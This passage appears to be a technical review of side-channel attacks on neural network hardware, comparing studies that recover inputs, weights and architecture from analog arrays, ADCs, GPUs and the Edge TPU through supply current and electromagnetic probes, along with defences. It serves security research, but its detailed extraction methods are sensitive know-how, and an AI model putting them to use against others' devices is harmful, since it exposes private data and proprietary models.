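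*Side Channel Vulnerability Analysis of Flexible Neuromorphic Circuits* (Pal, Sapui and Tahoori, 2025) compares analog and digital versions of four small classifiers. The attacker knows the general architecture and tries to recover the input, such as a sensor voltage, by measuring the supply current during normal use.

| Dataset | Inputs | Analog version | Digital version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 96.5% accuracy, 3.4 µW | 95.4% accuracy, 72 µW |
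| Cardio | 21 | 86.8% accuracy, 8.8 µW | 85.1% accuracy, 240 µW |
| Pendigits | 16 | 53.4% accuracy, 7.2 µW | 89.6% accuracy, 410 µW |
| Seeds | 7 | 88.1% accuracy, 3.1 µW | 86.2% accuracy, 111 µW |

For the digital version, the attacker used correlation power analysis (CPA) and predicted power from the number of bits that flip. The attacker could distinguish the correct inputs after about 1,500 traces, and the success rate levelled off at 70 to 85 per cent after 4,000 to 5,000 traces.

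In the analog version, resistors combine the input voltages and a transistor circuit applies a function similar to tanh, so the current depends on the input in a complicated way. Pal and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network to estimate the input voltage directly from the trace. The success rate rose slowly over the first 2,000 to 3,000 traces and reached 90 to 95 per cent after 8,000 to 9,000.

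They conclude that analog classifiers resist attack for longer but reveal more in the end. But the trace counts are hard to compare. CPA needs its traces from the victim, while the analog attack uses most of its traces to train the attacker's network, which can then estimate an input from a single new trace. An analog classifier could therefore be the easier target for someone who wants a private input, despite the higher count. They also used a different attack on each version, so the success rates do not show how much of the difference is due to the hardware.

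The analog result also depends on how Pal and colleagues produced the traces. They describe calculating 10,000 traces from non-linear formulas for the circuit's leakage, then adding noise and outliers. The attack network therefore learned to reverse formulas they had chosen. An estimated voltage never exactly matches the true one, and they do not state how close an estimate had to be to count as a success.

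The low power of these circuits would make a real measurement harder. At a supply of one volt, the analog Iris classifier would draw 3.4 microamperes, which would produce 34 microvolts across a ten-ohm shunt. The attacker could instead use a one-kilohm shunt, which would give 3.4 millivolts and hardly lower the supply voltage.

### Spiking networks and FlexSpy

In a spiking network, neurons exchange short pulses instead of continuous values. Sapui, Pal and Tahoori, in *FlexSpy* (2026), simulated power attacks on such networks in flexible electronics. During a pulse, the active synapses (the weighted connections between neurons) conduct and raise the supply current by

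$$\Delta I = V_{\text{head}} \sum_i g_i s_i$$

Here $V_{\text{head}}$ is the voltage at the neuron's input node, $g_i$ is the conductance of synapse $i$, and $s_i$ describes how active that synapse is. The formula resembles the one for the total current of a crossbar, with synapse activity in place of the row voltages.

The attacker has one shunt in the supply line and no signal that marks the start of a computation. The attacker finds the pulses by calculating how fast the current changes, because the current jumps at the beginning and end of each pulse. For each pulse window, the attacker records the average rise in current, the estimated number of spikes and the time between them. The tests used six datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series.

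A simple classifier inferred the class of the input from these values with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a trace from the right class higher than one from another class, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.85 at a low supply voltage and to 0.82 at high temperature. In a wearable health monitor, the class could be the diagnosis, although the input cannot be reconstructed from the class alone.

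The attack also estimated how often the neurons in each layer fire. The estimates had a normalised squared error of 0.14 and a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true rates, where 1 means that the estimates are proportional to the true rates. The cosine similarity is limited evidence of accuracy, because firing rates are never negative and even a poor guess can score high. For example, if the true rates were 1, 2, 3 and 2, a guess of equal rates would score 0.94. The near-linear relation between estimated and true rates on new traces is better evidence.

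From the same windows, the attacker could tell how many synapses were active, from none to four, with 87 per cent accuracy. The attacker identified which of four groups of inputs a signal came from with 83 per cent accuracy.

Sapui and colleagues repeated the attack on flexible recurrent networks, whose internal voltages change smoothly. These networks leaked less. On one dataset, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.82, and the error in estimating internal activity rose from 0.14 to 0.26.

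Whether the attack works in practice could depend on the position of the shunt. The simulation records the current at the output of the supply network, right next to the circuit. The simulated network includes resistances of 6 and 10 kilohms and a capacitance of 30 microfarads. A 6-kilohm resistor and a 30-microfarad capacitor have a time constant of 0.18 seconds, so a one-millisecond current pulse would reach only about half a per cent of its height on the battery side. The attacker would therefore have to place the shunt between the capacitor and the circuit.

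### What FlexSpy's defences achieve

Sapui and colleagues simulated two defences. Jitter shifts spike timing by up to 5 per cent. Balancing adds a small compensating current whenever a synapse is active, which cancels part of the rise. The table shows what share of the information about the secret each circuit block leaks in the most revealing time window, with 1 meaning all of it.

| Circuit block | Unprotected | Jitter | Balancing | Both |
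|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Charge | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Reset | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Jitter alone helps little, probably because the attacker finds each pulse in the trace and can follow it when it moves. Balancing works better because it reduces the current differences that the attacker measures.

With both defences, leakage fell by 50 to 70 per cent in the spiking networks and by 22 to 38 per cent in the recurrent ones. The paper's summary gives 38 to 70 per cent, which matches the results for one dataset, Symbols (38 per cent for the recurrent network and 70 per cent for the spiking one). In the spiking networks, the defences increased power consumption by 7 to 9 per cent and area by 3.5 to 5 per cent, and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

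The paper gives no AUC for the protected circuits, so it is unclear how often an attacker would still infer the right class. If the current differences shrink to 30 per cent of their original size, an attacker who can have the same input repeated needs about 11 times as many traces. The defence is more useful for an input that occurs only once.

### Whether the array or the ADC leaks

In PowerGAN, the array gave the clearer picture. However, Sapui and Tahoori found no leakage from the crossbar after a million traces, while the ADCs leaked after several thousand. Both studies simulated resistive crossbars.

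| | Wang and colleagues | Sapui and Tahoori |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | The input | The data stored in the array |
| Method | Power readings arranged as a picture, then a trained generator | CPA based on the number of ones, and a leakage test |
| Noise | Up to 20% of the largest value in the picture | A tenth of the signal's amplitude |
| Supply network | Not modelled | Modelled |
| Clearer signal | Array | ADCs |

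Much of the disagreement arises because the attacks target different secrets. The weights stay fixed while an image passes through the chip, so the array current varies with the input, and an attacker needs only that current to recover the image. An attacker who wants the weights has to distinguish between cells whose currents all rise and fall with the same input.

CPA can fail at this even without noise. In the earlier example, the attacker tried to tell a weight of 3 from a weight of 5 with the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. In an ideal crossbar, the current is proportional to the input whichever weight the cell holds. In both cases, its correlation with the predicted number of ones is 0.67 for a guess of 3 and 0.32 for a guess of 5, so the attacker would always choose 3. The failed CPA therefore does not prove that the crossbar's current is independent of the data.

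The leakage test's result is harder to explain, because the test needs no guesses. If it compared a fixed input with random ones, the array current should have differed between the two sets. With half a million traces in each set, the test would detect a difference of about 0.6 per cent of the current's standard deviation. The two averages are unlikely to be closer than that, though they could be by chance, for example if the fixed input switched on half the rows and random inputs did so on average.

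Noise does not explain the result either, since the array picture was still useful in the noisier simulation. The supply network weakens fast signals most, so it should affect the ADCs more than the slower array. The most likely explanation is still that the simulated crossbar measurement left out the row drivers.

Both the array-phase correlations that Sapui reported and a measured attack suggest that the array leaks. In that attack, Wilhelmstätter and colleagues recovered their images from the supply lines that drive the array, although their chip adds charges instead of currents.

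Both simulations show that the ADCs leak, since the image recovered from the ADCs in PowerGAN also showed the brain. Wang and colleagues attribute that image's lower detail partly to each reading combining 32 rounds of conversions. This cannot be the whole reason, because the array reading also combines all 128 columns. They also point out that array power is proportional to the input while the energy of a conversion is not, which is a more convincing explanation.

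An attacker who wants the input can therefore use the array's current, while one who wants the weights learns more from the ADCs. Protecting only the ADCs, as proposed by Sapui and Tahoori and by Goudzwaard, would make the weights harder to steal, but an attacker could still recover the input image from the array's current.

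## Power measurements on real converters and a fabricated chip

Measurements on real hardware began with stand-alone ADCs, the parts that digitise the signal from a microphone or a heart monitor. Even if a device encrypts its data after conversion, the ADC handles the signal unencrypted, which makes it a target. Analog neural network tiles contain the same types of ADC. If an attacker can read an ADC's output from its supply current, the same method might reveal a crossbar's column results.

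### Reading a converter's output from its supply

Takuji Miki and colleagues at Kobe University attacked a 10-bit successive-approximation ADC through its reference supply, which charges the capacitors during the binary search. They compared the measured waveforms with stored templates and recovered about 4.6 bits of the input, enough to distinguish 24 levels, compared with the ADC's 1,024.

Taehoon Jeong, Anantha Chandrakasan and Hae-Seung Lee at MIT got much further in *S2ADC* (2020). Their 12-bit ADC, made in a 65 nm process, has an on-chip buffer that blocks an attacker's access to the reference supply, so they measured the ordinary supply current. For this profiled attack, they fed a slowly rising voltage to one copy of the chip and recorded 500,000 conversions, which takes less than half a second at the ADC's speed. From each recording they kept only the highest and lowest current in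 every half clock period. They then trained twelve small neural networks on these values, each to predict one bit of the output.

The attack worked on three other copies of the chip, with seven input signals and 50,000 conversions per signal. The networks decoded each conversion from a single recording, without averaging. On one of the three chips, the decoded heartbeat signal matched the true one with an error that rounds to zero.

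The MIT group also attacked two commercial 12-bit ADCs from different manufacturers and decoded all but the last two bits with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Lee's *Secure Analog-to-Digital Converters* lists simple equipment, including shunts of 10 and 39 ohms and an amplifier with a gain of ten.

These ADCs are slower than those in an analog tile. Each conversion takes 800 nanoseconds in the MIT chip and, by the earlier estimate, about one nanosecond in the tile that Wang and colleagues modelled. The MIT group measured the ADC's supply pins separately from the chip's output drivers. They argue this is realistic for a sensor, where the ADC passes its results to other circuits on the same chip.

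Takahashi, Miki and Nagata (2023), in *An Analog Side-Channel Attack on a High-Speed Asynchronous SAR ADC*, tested a faster target, an 11-bit ADC that makes 48 million conversions per second. Two design features hinder an attacker. The ADC starts each comparison as soon as the last one ends, and a comparison takes longer when the two voltages are close, so the steps have no fixed timing. The ADC also has two mirrored halves, so inputs of +0.3 V and −0.3 V draw nearly the same current from the reference supply.

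The attack used one neural network to find the sign of the input and another to find its size. With recordings from five points, including the ground connection and the silicon substrate, it found the correct sign in 89.3 per cent of cases. The error in the size was 29 millivolts, but the error in the complete voltage was 312 millivolts. Wrong signs account for nearly all of the difference, since mistaking +0.5 V for −0.5 V is an error of a full volt. An attacker who reads weights from an ADC with mirrored halves could likewise find the size of a weight more reliably than its sign.

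Takahashi and colleagues built their measuring circuits into the chip next to the ADC, which gave them better access than a real attacker would have. These circuits take only two million samples per second, so they assemble each waveform from many conversions of the same steady voltage. The result shows that a fast ADC leaks its output inside the chip, but it doesn't show how much of that signal would reach a shunt outside the package.

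### Converters built to resist the attack

Both groups also built protected ADCs. Miki's adds a large offset during conversion, randomized by the comparator's thermal noise. This reduced the recovered information from 4.6 bits to 0.8 and enlarged the ADC by 7 per cent. According to *S2ADC*, the attacker could still read the highest bit of a test signal.

The MIT chip hides the supply current instead. Every block of the ADC draws its power from three small capacitor units that take turns. While one charges from the external supply, another powers the block, and the third discharges to a fixed voltage. Because each unit starts charging from the same voltage, it takes nearly the same charge however much the block used. Discarding the leftover charge wastes power, and the ADC's consumption rose from 83 to 159 microwatts. Its area grew by 47 per cent, from 0.34 to 0.50 square millimetres.

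With this protection switched on, Jeong and colleagues retrained the networks and repeated the attack. Accuracy for most bits fell to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. On one of the three target chips, the three highest bits remained somewhat easier to predict.

For the heartbeat signal, the typical error on that chip rose to 2,818 steps out of 4,096. An attacker who always guessed the middle of the range would never be wrong by more than 2,048 steps, so errors this large can't come from random guessing around the middle. The networks were consistently wrong, perhaps because the small remaining leakage differed between the training chip and the target. The test shows that a profile from one protected chip doesn't work on another, but an attacker who built the profile on the target itself might do better.

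A month after the conference paper, Jeong (2020) reported in *Secure analog-to-digital conversion against power side-channel attack* that a stronger attack weakened the protection. The attack used convolutional neural networks and exploited smaller, indirect leakage from the capacitor units. The protection still concealed a significant part of the information.

A simulation of a different ADC also suggests that a defence that stops one attack may leave enough information for another. In *A Power Side-Channel Attack on Flash ADC*, Chen and Savidis protected a 4-bit converter by making the timing of its comparators depend on earlier inputs. The accuracy of their own attack, based on peak power, fell to about 50 per cent for every bit. They conclude that all the attacks they tried failed, but a convolutional network still predicted the lowest bit correctly 77 per cent of the time.

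Two further MIT chips, both from 2022, randomise the conversion. *Randomized Switching SAR (RS-SAR) ADC Protections* says this is partly because evening out the supply current does not hide the local currents from a probe held directly above the ADC. In this chip, a random number generator decides when each capacitor switches, and the comparator runs all the time so that an attacker cannot tell when a conversion begins. According to MIT News' *Stronger security for smart devices*, this takes 14 per cent more area.

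The other chip, *RaM-SAR*, starts the binary search at a random point and uses two comparators to test two thresholds at once. It makes 25 million conversions per second and needs no extra area. It uses 11.3 femtojoules per conversion step, a standard measure of ADC efficiency, compared with 54.3 for the protected chip from 2020. The savings in energy and area make randomisation more practical for an analog neural network chip, which can contain thousands of ADCs.

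*RaM-SAR* chooses among thousands of conversion sequences. Lee describes a later version with an average of nine trillion possible power traces for each output value, if the random numbers are truly random. Lee also reports that the attack's errors were small without protection and large with it.

The number of possible traces does not measure security, though. If an output of 200 drew slightly more current on average than an output of 50, an attacker could distinguish them by averaging, however many sequences were possible. The attack Lee describes decodes one conversion at a time, which is the right test for a private signal that occurs once. A protected ADC that passes this test could still leak the weights to an attacker who can repeat each conversion thousands of times.

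### Driving one row at a time

An attacker who knows an ADC's output has the result of a whole column, which combines up to 128 weights in the tiles described earlier. To separate these weights, Siyadatzadeh and colleagues propose in *TraceFormer* that the attacker apply a voltage to one row of the crossbar and zero volts to all the others, so each column carries the current of a single cell.

In the worked example from the first section, the attacker would apply 0.2 V to row 1 and nothing to row 2. The columns would then carry 2, 8 and 10 microamperes. Dividing each current by 0.2 V gives conductances of 10, 40 and 50 microsiemens. The total current of 20 microamperes would give only the sum of the conductances.

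The tile in *TraceFormer* has one ADC, and a switch connects the columns to it in turn, so each conversion involves one weight. The attacker records the power of each conversion, and a trained neural network translates the recording into the ADC's output. A 128-by-128 crossbar would need 16,384 conversions, or about 1.6 million if each were repeated a hundred times. If each recording were as long as those in the experiment, these 1.6 million recordings would take about 16 seconds. In a tile with four ADCs running at once, four weights would overlap in each recording.

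The attacker has to control the inputs to the crossbar, which is easiest in the first layer. If that layer is convolutional, a black picture with one white pixel is enough. As a 3 by 3 window moves across the picture, the white pixel appears in each of the window's nine positions and so drives nine different rows, one after another. With colour pictures, the attacker would use a red, a green and a blue pixel far enough apart that no window contains two of them. The method fails if the device first subtracts an average brightness from the picture, because black pixels then no longer give zero.

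### What the TraceFormer experiment measured

Siyadatzadeh and colleagues tested inferring ADC output from power measurements, but not extracting weights. Their hardware had no crossbar and only half an ADC.

The ADC was the oscillator-based type described earlier. Its digital half, which counts the oscillator's cycles, ran on an FPGA, a chip that users can configure as almost any digital circuit. A small microcontroller board replaced the oscillator and sent pulses at programmed rates. A capture device recorded the FPGA's power at 105 million samples per second.

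The eight-bit ADC had 256 possible outputs. The researchers recorded each output 100 times, giving 25,600 training traces of 1,024 samples each. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, and five alternatives on these traces. The table shows the accuracy of each on new traces from the same setup. The last column shows how many complete outputs would be correct if the accuracy is per bit and errors in different bits are independent.

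| Network | Reported accuracy | Complete 8-bit outputs, if the accuracy is per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 64% | 3% |
| Generative adversarial | 68% | 5% |
| Recurrent | 70% | 6% |
| Long short-term memory | 81% | 19% |
| Temporal convolutional | 84% | 25% |
| Transformer | 93% | 56% |

The paper does not define accuracy, but it is probably measured per bit, because the transformer predicts each bit separately and is trained on errors counted bit by bit. Guessing would then score 50 per cent, and the convolutional network's 64 per cent would be a weak result. If accuracy is instead measured on complete outputs, guessing would score 0.4 per cent and all six networks would have done well.

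Repeating the measurement could correct many of the errors. With 93 per cent accuracy per bit, taking the majority of three recordings for each bit would raise the share of correct outputs from 56 to about 89 per cent, as long as the errors are independent between recordings. It would not help if the network misread the same value every time. The size of an error depends on the bit, since a mistake in the highest bit changes the output by 128 and a mistake in the lowest by 1.

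The transformer's accuracy stayed high when the researchers changed the supply voltage to between 0.8 and 1.1 V and the clock to 20 or 80 MHz, while the two next-best networks became much less accurate. They don't report testing it on a second board, although an attacker would probably have to train on one chip and attack another. The *S2ADC* experiment is stronger in this respect because it used separate chips for training and attack.

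The emulation could have made the attack easier or harder. An FPGA uses more power than a dedicated circuit for the same logic, which gives a larger signal. But a real oscillator would draw more power at higher frequencies, and the measurement did not include this source of leakage.

### Whether one cell is enough for the ADC

The experiment also could not show whether an ADC built for a whole column would detect the current of a single cell, a problem that limited the simulated attack by Wu and colleagues.

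Suppose a column has 128 cells of up to 100 microsiemens, each at 0.2 V. The largest possible column current is 2.56 milliamperes, so an eight-bit ADC that covers the full range has steps of 10 microamperes. A single cell carries at most 20 microamperes, so the ADC's output for it would be 0, 1 or 2, which is too few values to distinguish the cell's 16 levels.

Designers often choose a narrower ADC range, because real column currents rarely come close to the maximum. If the range is an eighth of the maximum, one step is 1.25 microamperes. Neighbouring levels differ by 1.3 microamperes, so the ADC could barely separate them.

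An attacker could try to get around a coarse ADC by first switching on other rows to bring the column current close to the boundary between two outputs. Whether adding the target row then changed the output would depend on its weight. Repeating this with different sets of rows would narrow down the weight. It would take many more conversions, and Siyadatzadeh and colleagues did not test it.

### A brain scan from a fabricated array

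Wilhelmstätter and colleagues, from the universities of Ulm and Stuttgart, carried out the first measured attack on a complete analog array. Their charge-domain array, made in a 28 nm process, is about 0.28 by 0.24 millimetres.

The array stores 256 by 32 weights in SRAM. Each weight has a sign and five further bits, which occupy five physical columns, so there are 160 columns. The input arrives one bit at a time, 200 million times per second. Before each step, the circuit sets the capacitors to 0.45 V. A cell then drives its capacitor to 0.9 V for a result of +1 and to 0 V for a result of −1, or leaves it at 0.45 V for a result of 0. If the input bit is 0, the result is always 0.

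The supply current therefore rises with the number of ones among the input bits.

The researchers put a 10-ohm shunt into each of the two supply lines, at 0.45 V and 0.9 V. They amplified the signal about 18 times and recorded it with an oscilloscope at 25 billion samples per second, or 125 samples for each input bit. An attacker needs access to the supply pins of a packaged chip and must know the array's size and that its input is bit-serial, which could be learned by taking apart another copy. The attacker does not need the weights, control of the inputs or a set of training pictures.

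The array ran the convolutions of VGG-16, an image-recognition network from 2014, adapted to classify brain scans. The attack uses only the first layer, which moves a 3 by 3 window across the picture one pixel at a time. Each window on a greyscale picture contains nine values, or 27 if the device copies the picture into three colour channels. The remaining rows of the array receive zeros, so the signal came from a small part of the array, with little unrelated activity from the rest.

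The attacker divides the trace into steps, eight for each window position. For position $i$ and input bit $j$, the attacker takes the largest absolute value among the 125 samples, $a_{ij}$, and rescales it so that the weakest step in the trace scores 0 and the strongest scores 1:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

Suppose the peaks range from 20 to 100 millivolts. A step with a peak of 60 millivolts then scores 0.5. The eight scores of a position, weighted by the place value of their bits, give the brightness of one pixel:

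$$b_i = \sum_{j=0}^{7} 2^j\, \tilde a_{ij}$$

If all eight steps have a score of 0.5, the pixel has a brightness of 127.5 out of 255. The pixels form the picture when arranged by window position.

The calculation is simple enough for a spreadsheet, but it is sensitive to noise. One false peak of 180 millivolts in the example would double the range and make most of the picture about half as bright. The shapes would remain, and the attacker could correct the brightness afterwards.

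Wilhelmstätter and colleagues do not mention averaging over repeated runs. If one run was enough, the attack would work on an image that passes through the chip only once. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for VGG-16, one pass over all the window positions takes about two milliseconds.

### How good the recovered picture is

The test picture was a brain scan that CEA, a French research organisation, published in April 2024. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues compared the recovered pictures with the original using MSSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures. They also calculated an ideal picture from the true share of ones in each input step, without any measurement.

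| Picture recovered from | MSSIM with the original | MSSIM with the ideal picture |
|---|---|---|
| True input bits | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 V supply | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.45 V supply | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The ideal picture falls short of 1 because each reading combines a window of pixels, which blurs the scan. One likely cause of the further drop from 0.92 to 0.71 is measurement noise. Another is that the chip gives more weight to pixels whose rows store more ones, while the ideal picture weights all pixels in a window equally.

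Measurements of the 0.9 V supply revealed more than those of the 0.45 V supply. This may be because the 0.9 V supply delivers charge only for results of +1, whereas the 0.45 V supply resets capacitors from both higher and lower voltages, producing currents that partly cancel. The paper does not examine this explanation.

All the main structures of the scan remain visible. The scores are harder to interpret than the pictures, because Wilhelmstätter and colleagues judge them mainly by whether they are well above 0. Scans of other people might also score above 0, and neither this paper nor the one on PowerGAN compares the recovered picture with such scans.

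Even so, this is stronger evidence than PowerGAN, the earlier simulated attack, because the currents are real and the attack used no trained generator that could have added plausible details. It confirms that readings from the first layer form a picture, and extends that finding to a charge-domain chip, where no attack of this kind had been simulated. It does not confirm the simulations of RRAM arrays, whose currents depend on different physics.

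The paper shows one picture from one array. A commercial chip would probably have many arrays on the same supply. If four of them processed different quarters of a picture at the same time, each reading would combine a window from each quarter, and the quarters would overlap in the recovered picture. Voltage regulators on the chip could also keep an attacker from reaching the two supply lines separately.

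The experiment recovered no weights, but the circuit suggests that an attacker could learn something about them by driving one row at a time. The charge from the 0.9 V supply would depend mainly on the number of ones in the row's positive weights. The 0.45 V supply would add information about the negative weights when it recharges their capacitors. Two readings per row might therefore separate positive from negative weights, which the total current of a resistive crossbar with paired cells cannot do. However, this would give only 512 numbers for 8,192 weights, so the attacker would still need the ADCs to find the rest.

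### Later work and commercial chips

A limited search of research papers up to early December 2026 found no second measured attack on an analog in-memory chip. Later work still relies on simulation. *ARMOR-IMC* (July 2026) considers an attacker who monitors the total power of an analog array with magnetic memory cells, and models the array in the simulator IMAC-Sim. Sorrentino and colleagues see a need to test both attacks and defences on real devices.

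The same search found no attack on the inputs, weights or architecture of a commercial analog neural network chip. It did not cover news reports or look for individual products by name, so it could have missed a test by a security company or a manufacturer. The closest published results on commercial products are MIT's attacks on the two ADCs, which are separate components with accessible supply pins.

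## Evidence on electromagnetic and acoustic emissions

All the measured attacks on analog hardware described so far used electrical connections to the chip, but an attacker can measure magnetic fields and sound without them. A search of research papers up to early December 2026 found no electromagnetic or acoustic measurements of an analog neural network chip. The closest work is electromagnetic tests of stand-alone ADCs, such as those on MIT's RS-SAR chip. For now, the argument that analog neural networks could leak information through either channel is based on physics and on measurements of digital chips.

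### What a coil above a chip picks up

A current $I$ in a long straight wire creates a magnetic field around it. At a distance $r$, its strength is

$$B = \frac{\mu_0 I}{2\pi r}$$

where $\mu_0$ is a constant, $4\pi \times 10^{-7}$ in standard units. A coil responds only to changes in this field. With $N$ turns of area $A$, facing the field, it produces a voltage of

$$V = N A\,\frac{dB}{dt}$$

Suppose an attacker places a coil, a single square turn of wire 0.2 mm on each side, 0.2 mm from a current. If the current rises by one milliampere in one nanosecond, the magnetic field at the coil rises by one microtesla and the coil produces about 40 microvolts, so the attacker needs an amplifier. If the same rise takes ten nanoseconds, the coil produces only 4 microvolts, and a steady current produces no voltage.

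With bit-serial input, a resistive crossbar's current rises at the start of each input step and then stays nearly constant until the step ends. A shunt measures the current throughout the step, but a coil registers only the rise and the fall. An attacker can integrate the coil's voltage over the rise to find how much the current rose, which depends on the row sums of the active rows. A coil picks up the short current bursts of a charge-domain array more readily, so such a chip could be more exposed to a probe than its low power consumption suggests.

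The coil's position matters because supply current flows out and back in a loop, and the fields of the outgoing and returning wires largely cancel at a distance. Far from a small loop, the field falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the coil's distance reduces it to an eighth. This is why a coil close to the chip can distinguish the circuits beneath it from others on the chip.

A magnetic sensor can also measure the total current, which gives an attacker much the same information as a shunt without cutting the supply line. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), a three-dollar induction coil on the power cable of a graphics processor (GPU) revealed the layers of the network that the GPU was running.

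### Whether a probe could separate tiles

The attack that Wang and colleagues simulated in 2022 needs a separate trace from each tile. They argue that a magnetic probe could record one tile without overlap from its neighbours. A manufactured tile with 128 by 128 cells, the size they modelled, measures 0.5 by 0.5 mm, and magnetic probes can resolve less than a millimetre. They simulated power traces but not magnetic fields, and they took no physical measurements. Their later paper on PowerGAN repeats the suggestion and lists probing as a non-invasive technique.

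How well a probe can separate one tile's emissions from its neighbours' depends on the height of the coil as well as the probe's resolution. The table compares the neighbours' field at the coil with the field of the tile directly below. In this model, each tile is a small flat current loop at the tile's centre, and all tiles draw the same current at the same moment.

| Height of the coil above the circuits | One adjacent tile | All eight neighbours together |
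|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 0.3% | 2% |
| 0.5 mm | 9% | 35% |
| 1 mm | 50% | 310% |

The argument holds at a distance of a tenth of a millimetre, but at one millimetre the neighbours together produce three times as much signal as the target. The plastic over a packaged chip is often several tenths of a millimetre thick, so the attacker would probably have to open the package, which would make the attack invasive by Wang and colleagues' own definition.

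Smaller tiles require an even closer probe. The charge-domain array that Wilhelmstätter and colleagues attacked measures 0.28 by 0.24 mm. If a chip packed such arrays side by side, the coil would need to sit about half as high above the chip to separate their signals equally well. The supply wiring also makes the tiles harder to separate, because the current for one tile may cross the chip above several others before reaching it.

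The attack would tolerate some overlap between signals from different tiles. The attacker can hold back the next picture, so the tiles of other layers are mostly idle while one layer runs. The remaining overlap comes from tiles of the same layer, which start together and perform the same number of operations. The attacker could still read the order and type of the layers from the mixed signal. Counting columns would be harder, because the attacker has to notice that the ADCs of one tile stop earlier than those next to it. To find the kernel size, Wang and colleagues compare the average power of the arrays, which a coil does not measure, so the attacker would have to compare the heights of the current steps instead.

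A single probe also records only one place at a time, so an attacker measuring the 23 tiles in the simulation would have to move the probe to each tile and run the same image again.

### Measured attacks on digital chips

Attacks on digital hardware give a better idea of what a probe can achieve in practice. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), presented at a security conference as *CSI NN* (2019), described an attack on a microcontroller. Later attacks targeted commercial products. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) and *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracted weights from NVIDIA GPUs. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for neural networks.

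| Attack | Target | Position of the probe | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CSI NN* | 8-bit microcontroller | At the opened chip | Layers, activation functions and weights |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano | On the circuit board, between supply capacitors | Weights from the first two layers |
| *TPUXtract* | Edge TPU | Over the strongest of 100 spots on the chip | Architecture |
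| *Kraken*, near field | Jetson Orin Nano | At the bare silicon, over one block of the GPU | All 288 weights of the first layer |
| *Kraken*, far field | GeForce RTX 4090 | 25 cm away, and 100 cm away behind glass | Hints about single weights |

The microcontroller performs one multiplication after another, so each neuron appears in the trace as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function. Batina and colleagues identified the function by its duration, which is about 6 microseconds for ReLU, 185 for tanh, 189 for sigmoid and 814 for softmax. Tanh and sigmoid have similar averages, but their times vary differently with the input. Using CPA on 1,000 traces, the researchers recovered the weights to within about 0.01 of their true values. They also report success on a 32-bit microcontroller, although Kurian and colleagues list weight extraction from that chip as unsuccessful.

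A GPU runs many calculations at once, which makes its traces much noisier. It still computes each weighted sum in steps, however, and keeps the running total in a register, which *BarraCUDA* exploits. An attacker who knows the inputs and the total so far can predict how many bits in the register will flip for each candidate value of the next weight. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 candidates. The attack needed up to 20 million traces, and recording them on the Jetson Nano took ten days.

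According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, the attack collected about 15 million traces in those ten days, or 17 per second. At that rate, the 864,000 traces estimated earlier for an attack on 108 analog tiles would take 14 hours instead of 15 minutes.

*BarraCUDA* placed its probe between two capacitors in the Jetson Nano's power supply. It also found usable spots on the surface of the chip, but preferred the gap between the capacitors because it needed no detailed scan. The field there comes from current flowing to the chip, so the attack does little to show that a probe can isolate one part of a chip.

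*Kraken* targets a GPU's tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction and so resemble a crossbar more than a microcontroller does. The researchers photographed the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon, and placed the probe over one of the GPU's processing blocks. One instruction combines the same weights with 16 sets of inputs. The attack predicts the bit flips in all 16 results and adds them up, whereas *BarraCUDA* predicted those in only one result.

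Each of these results depends on four weights, so the attacker sets three of the four inputs to zero. The paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. Both figures are far below the millions that *BarraCUDA* needed. For one weight, combining three moments in the trace reduced the number to just over 10,000.

### Architecture, inputs and longer distances

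In *TPUXtract*, the attacker loads test networks onto the victim's own device. A layer can have 5,530 configurations. The attacker records one trace for each, keeps the configuration whose trace best matches the victim's, and moves on to the next layer. At about three hours per layer, a 63-layer network takes about eight days.

The method identified the settings of 18 real networks with an average accuracy of 99.91 per cent. In one error, it miscounted a layer's outputs as 963 instead of 965. The tests relied on the attacker correctly guessing which earlier layers feed into a layer that merges two branches, so recovering the complete architecture is harder than the accuracy figure suggests.

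Attackers can also recover inputs from the Edge TPU. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues (2026) combined a profiled attack with a generative network to reconstruct images that the chip had processed, and did so with several network architectures. The attack applies PowerGAN's general approach to measured signals from a digital chip and carries the same risk of invented detail.

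All these attacks need a probe close to the hardware, usually with the heat sink removed, but in the far-field part of *Kraken*, an antenna picked up radio waves from a desktop GPU running the language model Llama 3.2 1B. The GPU's 2,565 MHz clock signal acts as a carrier wave whose strength varies slightly with the data. The recordings clearly showed how many tokens, or word fragments, the model generated.

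The far-field result for weights is much weaker. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and had to choose the eighth from 5,106 candidates. After two million traces from a metre away, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They say the practical use is limited, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* calls full recovery of exact weights under realistic conditions an open challenge.

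### What would carry over to an analog array

Scanning the chip for the strongest signal works on any hardware. An attacker could find the arrays by filtering the signal at the frequency of their input clock, and the adders by filtering at the frequency of the digital logic. The near-field probe in *Kraken* covers 30 MHz to 3 GHz, which includes both the 50 MHz input clock and the 500 MHz logic of the tile that Wang and colleagues modelled.

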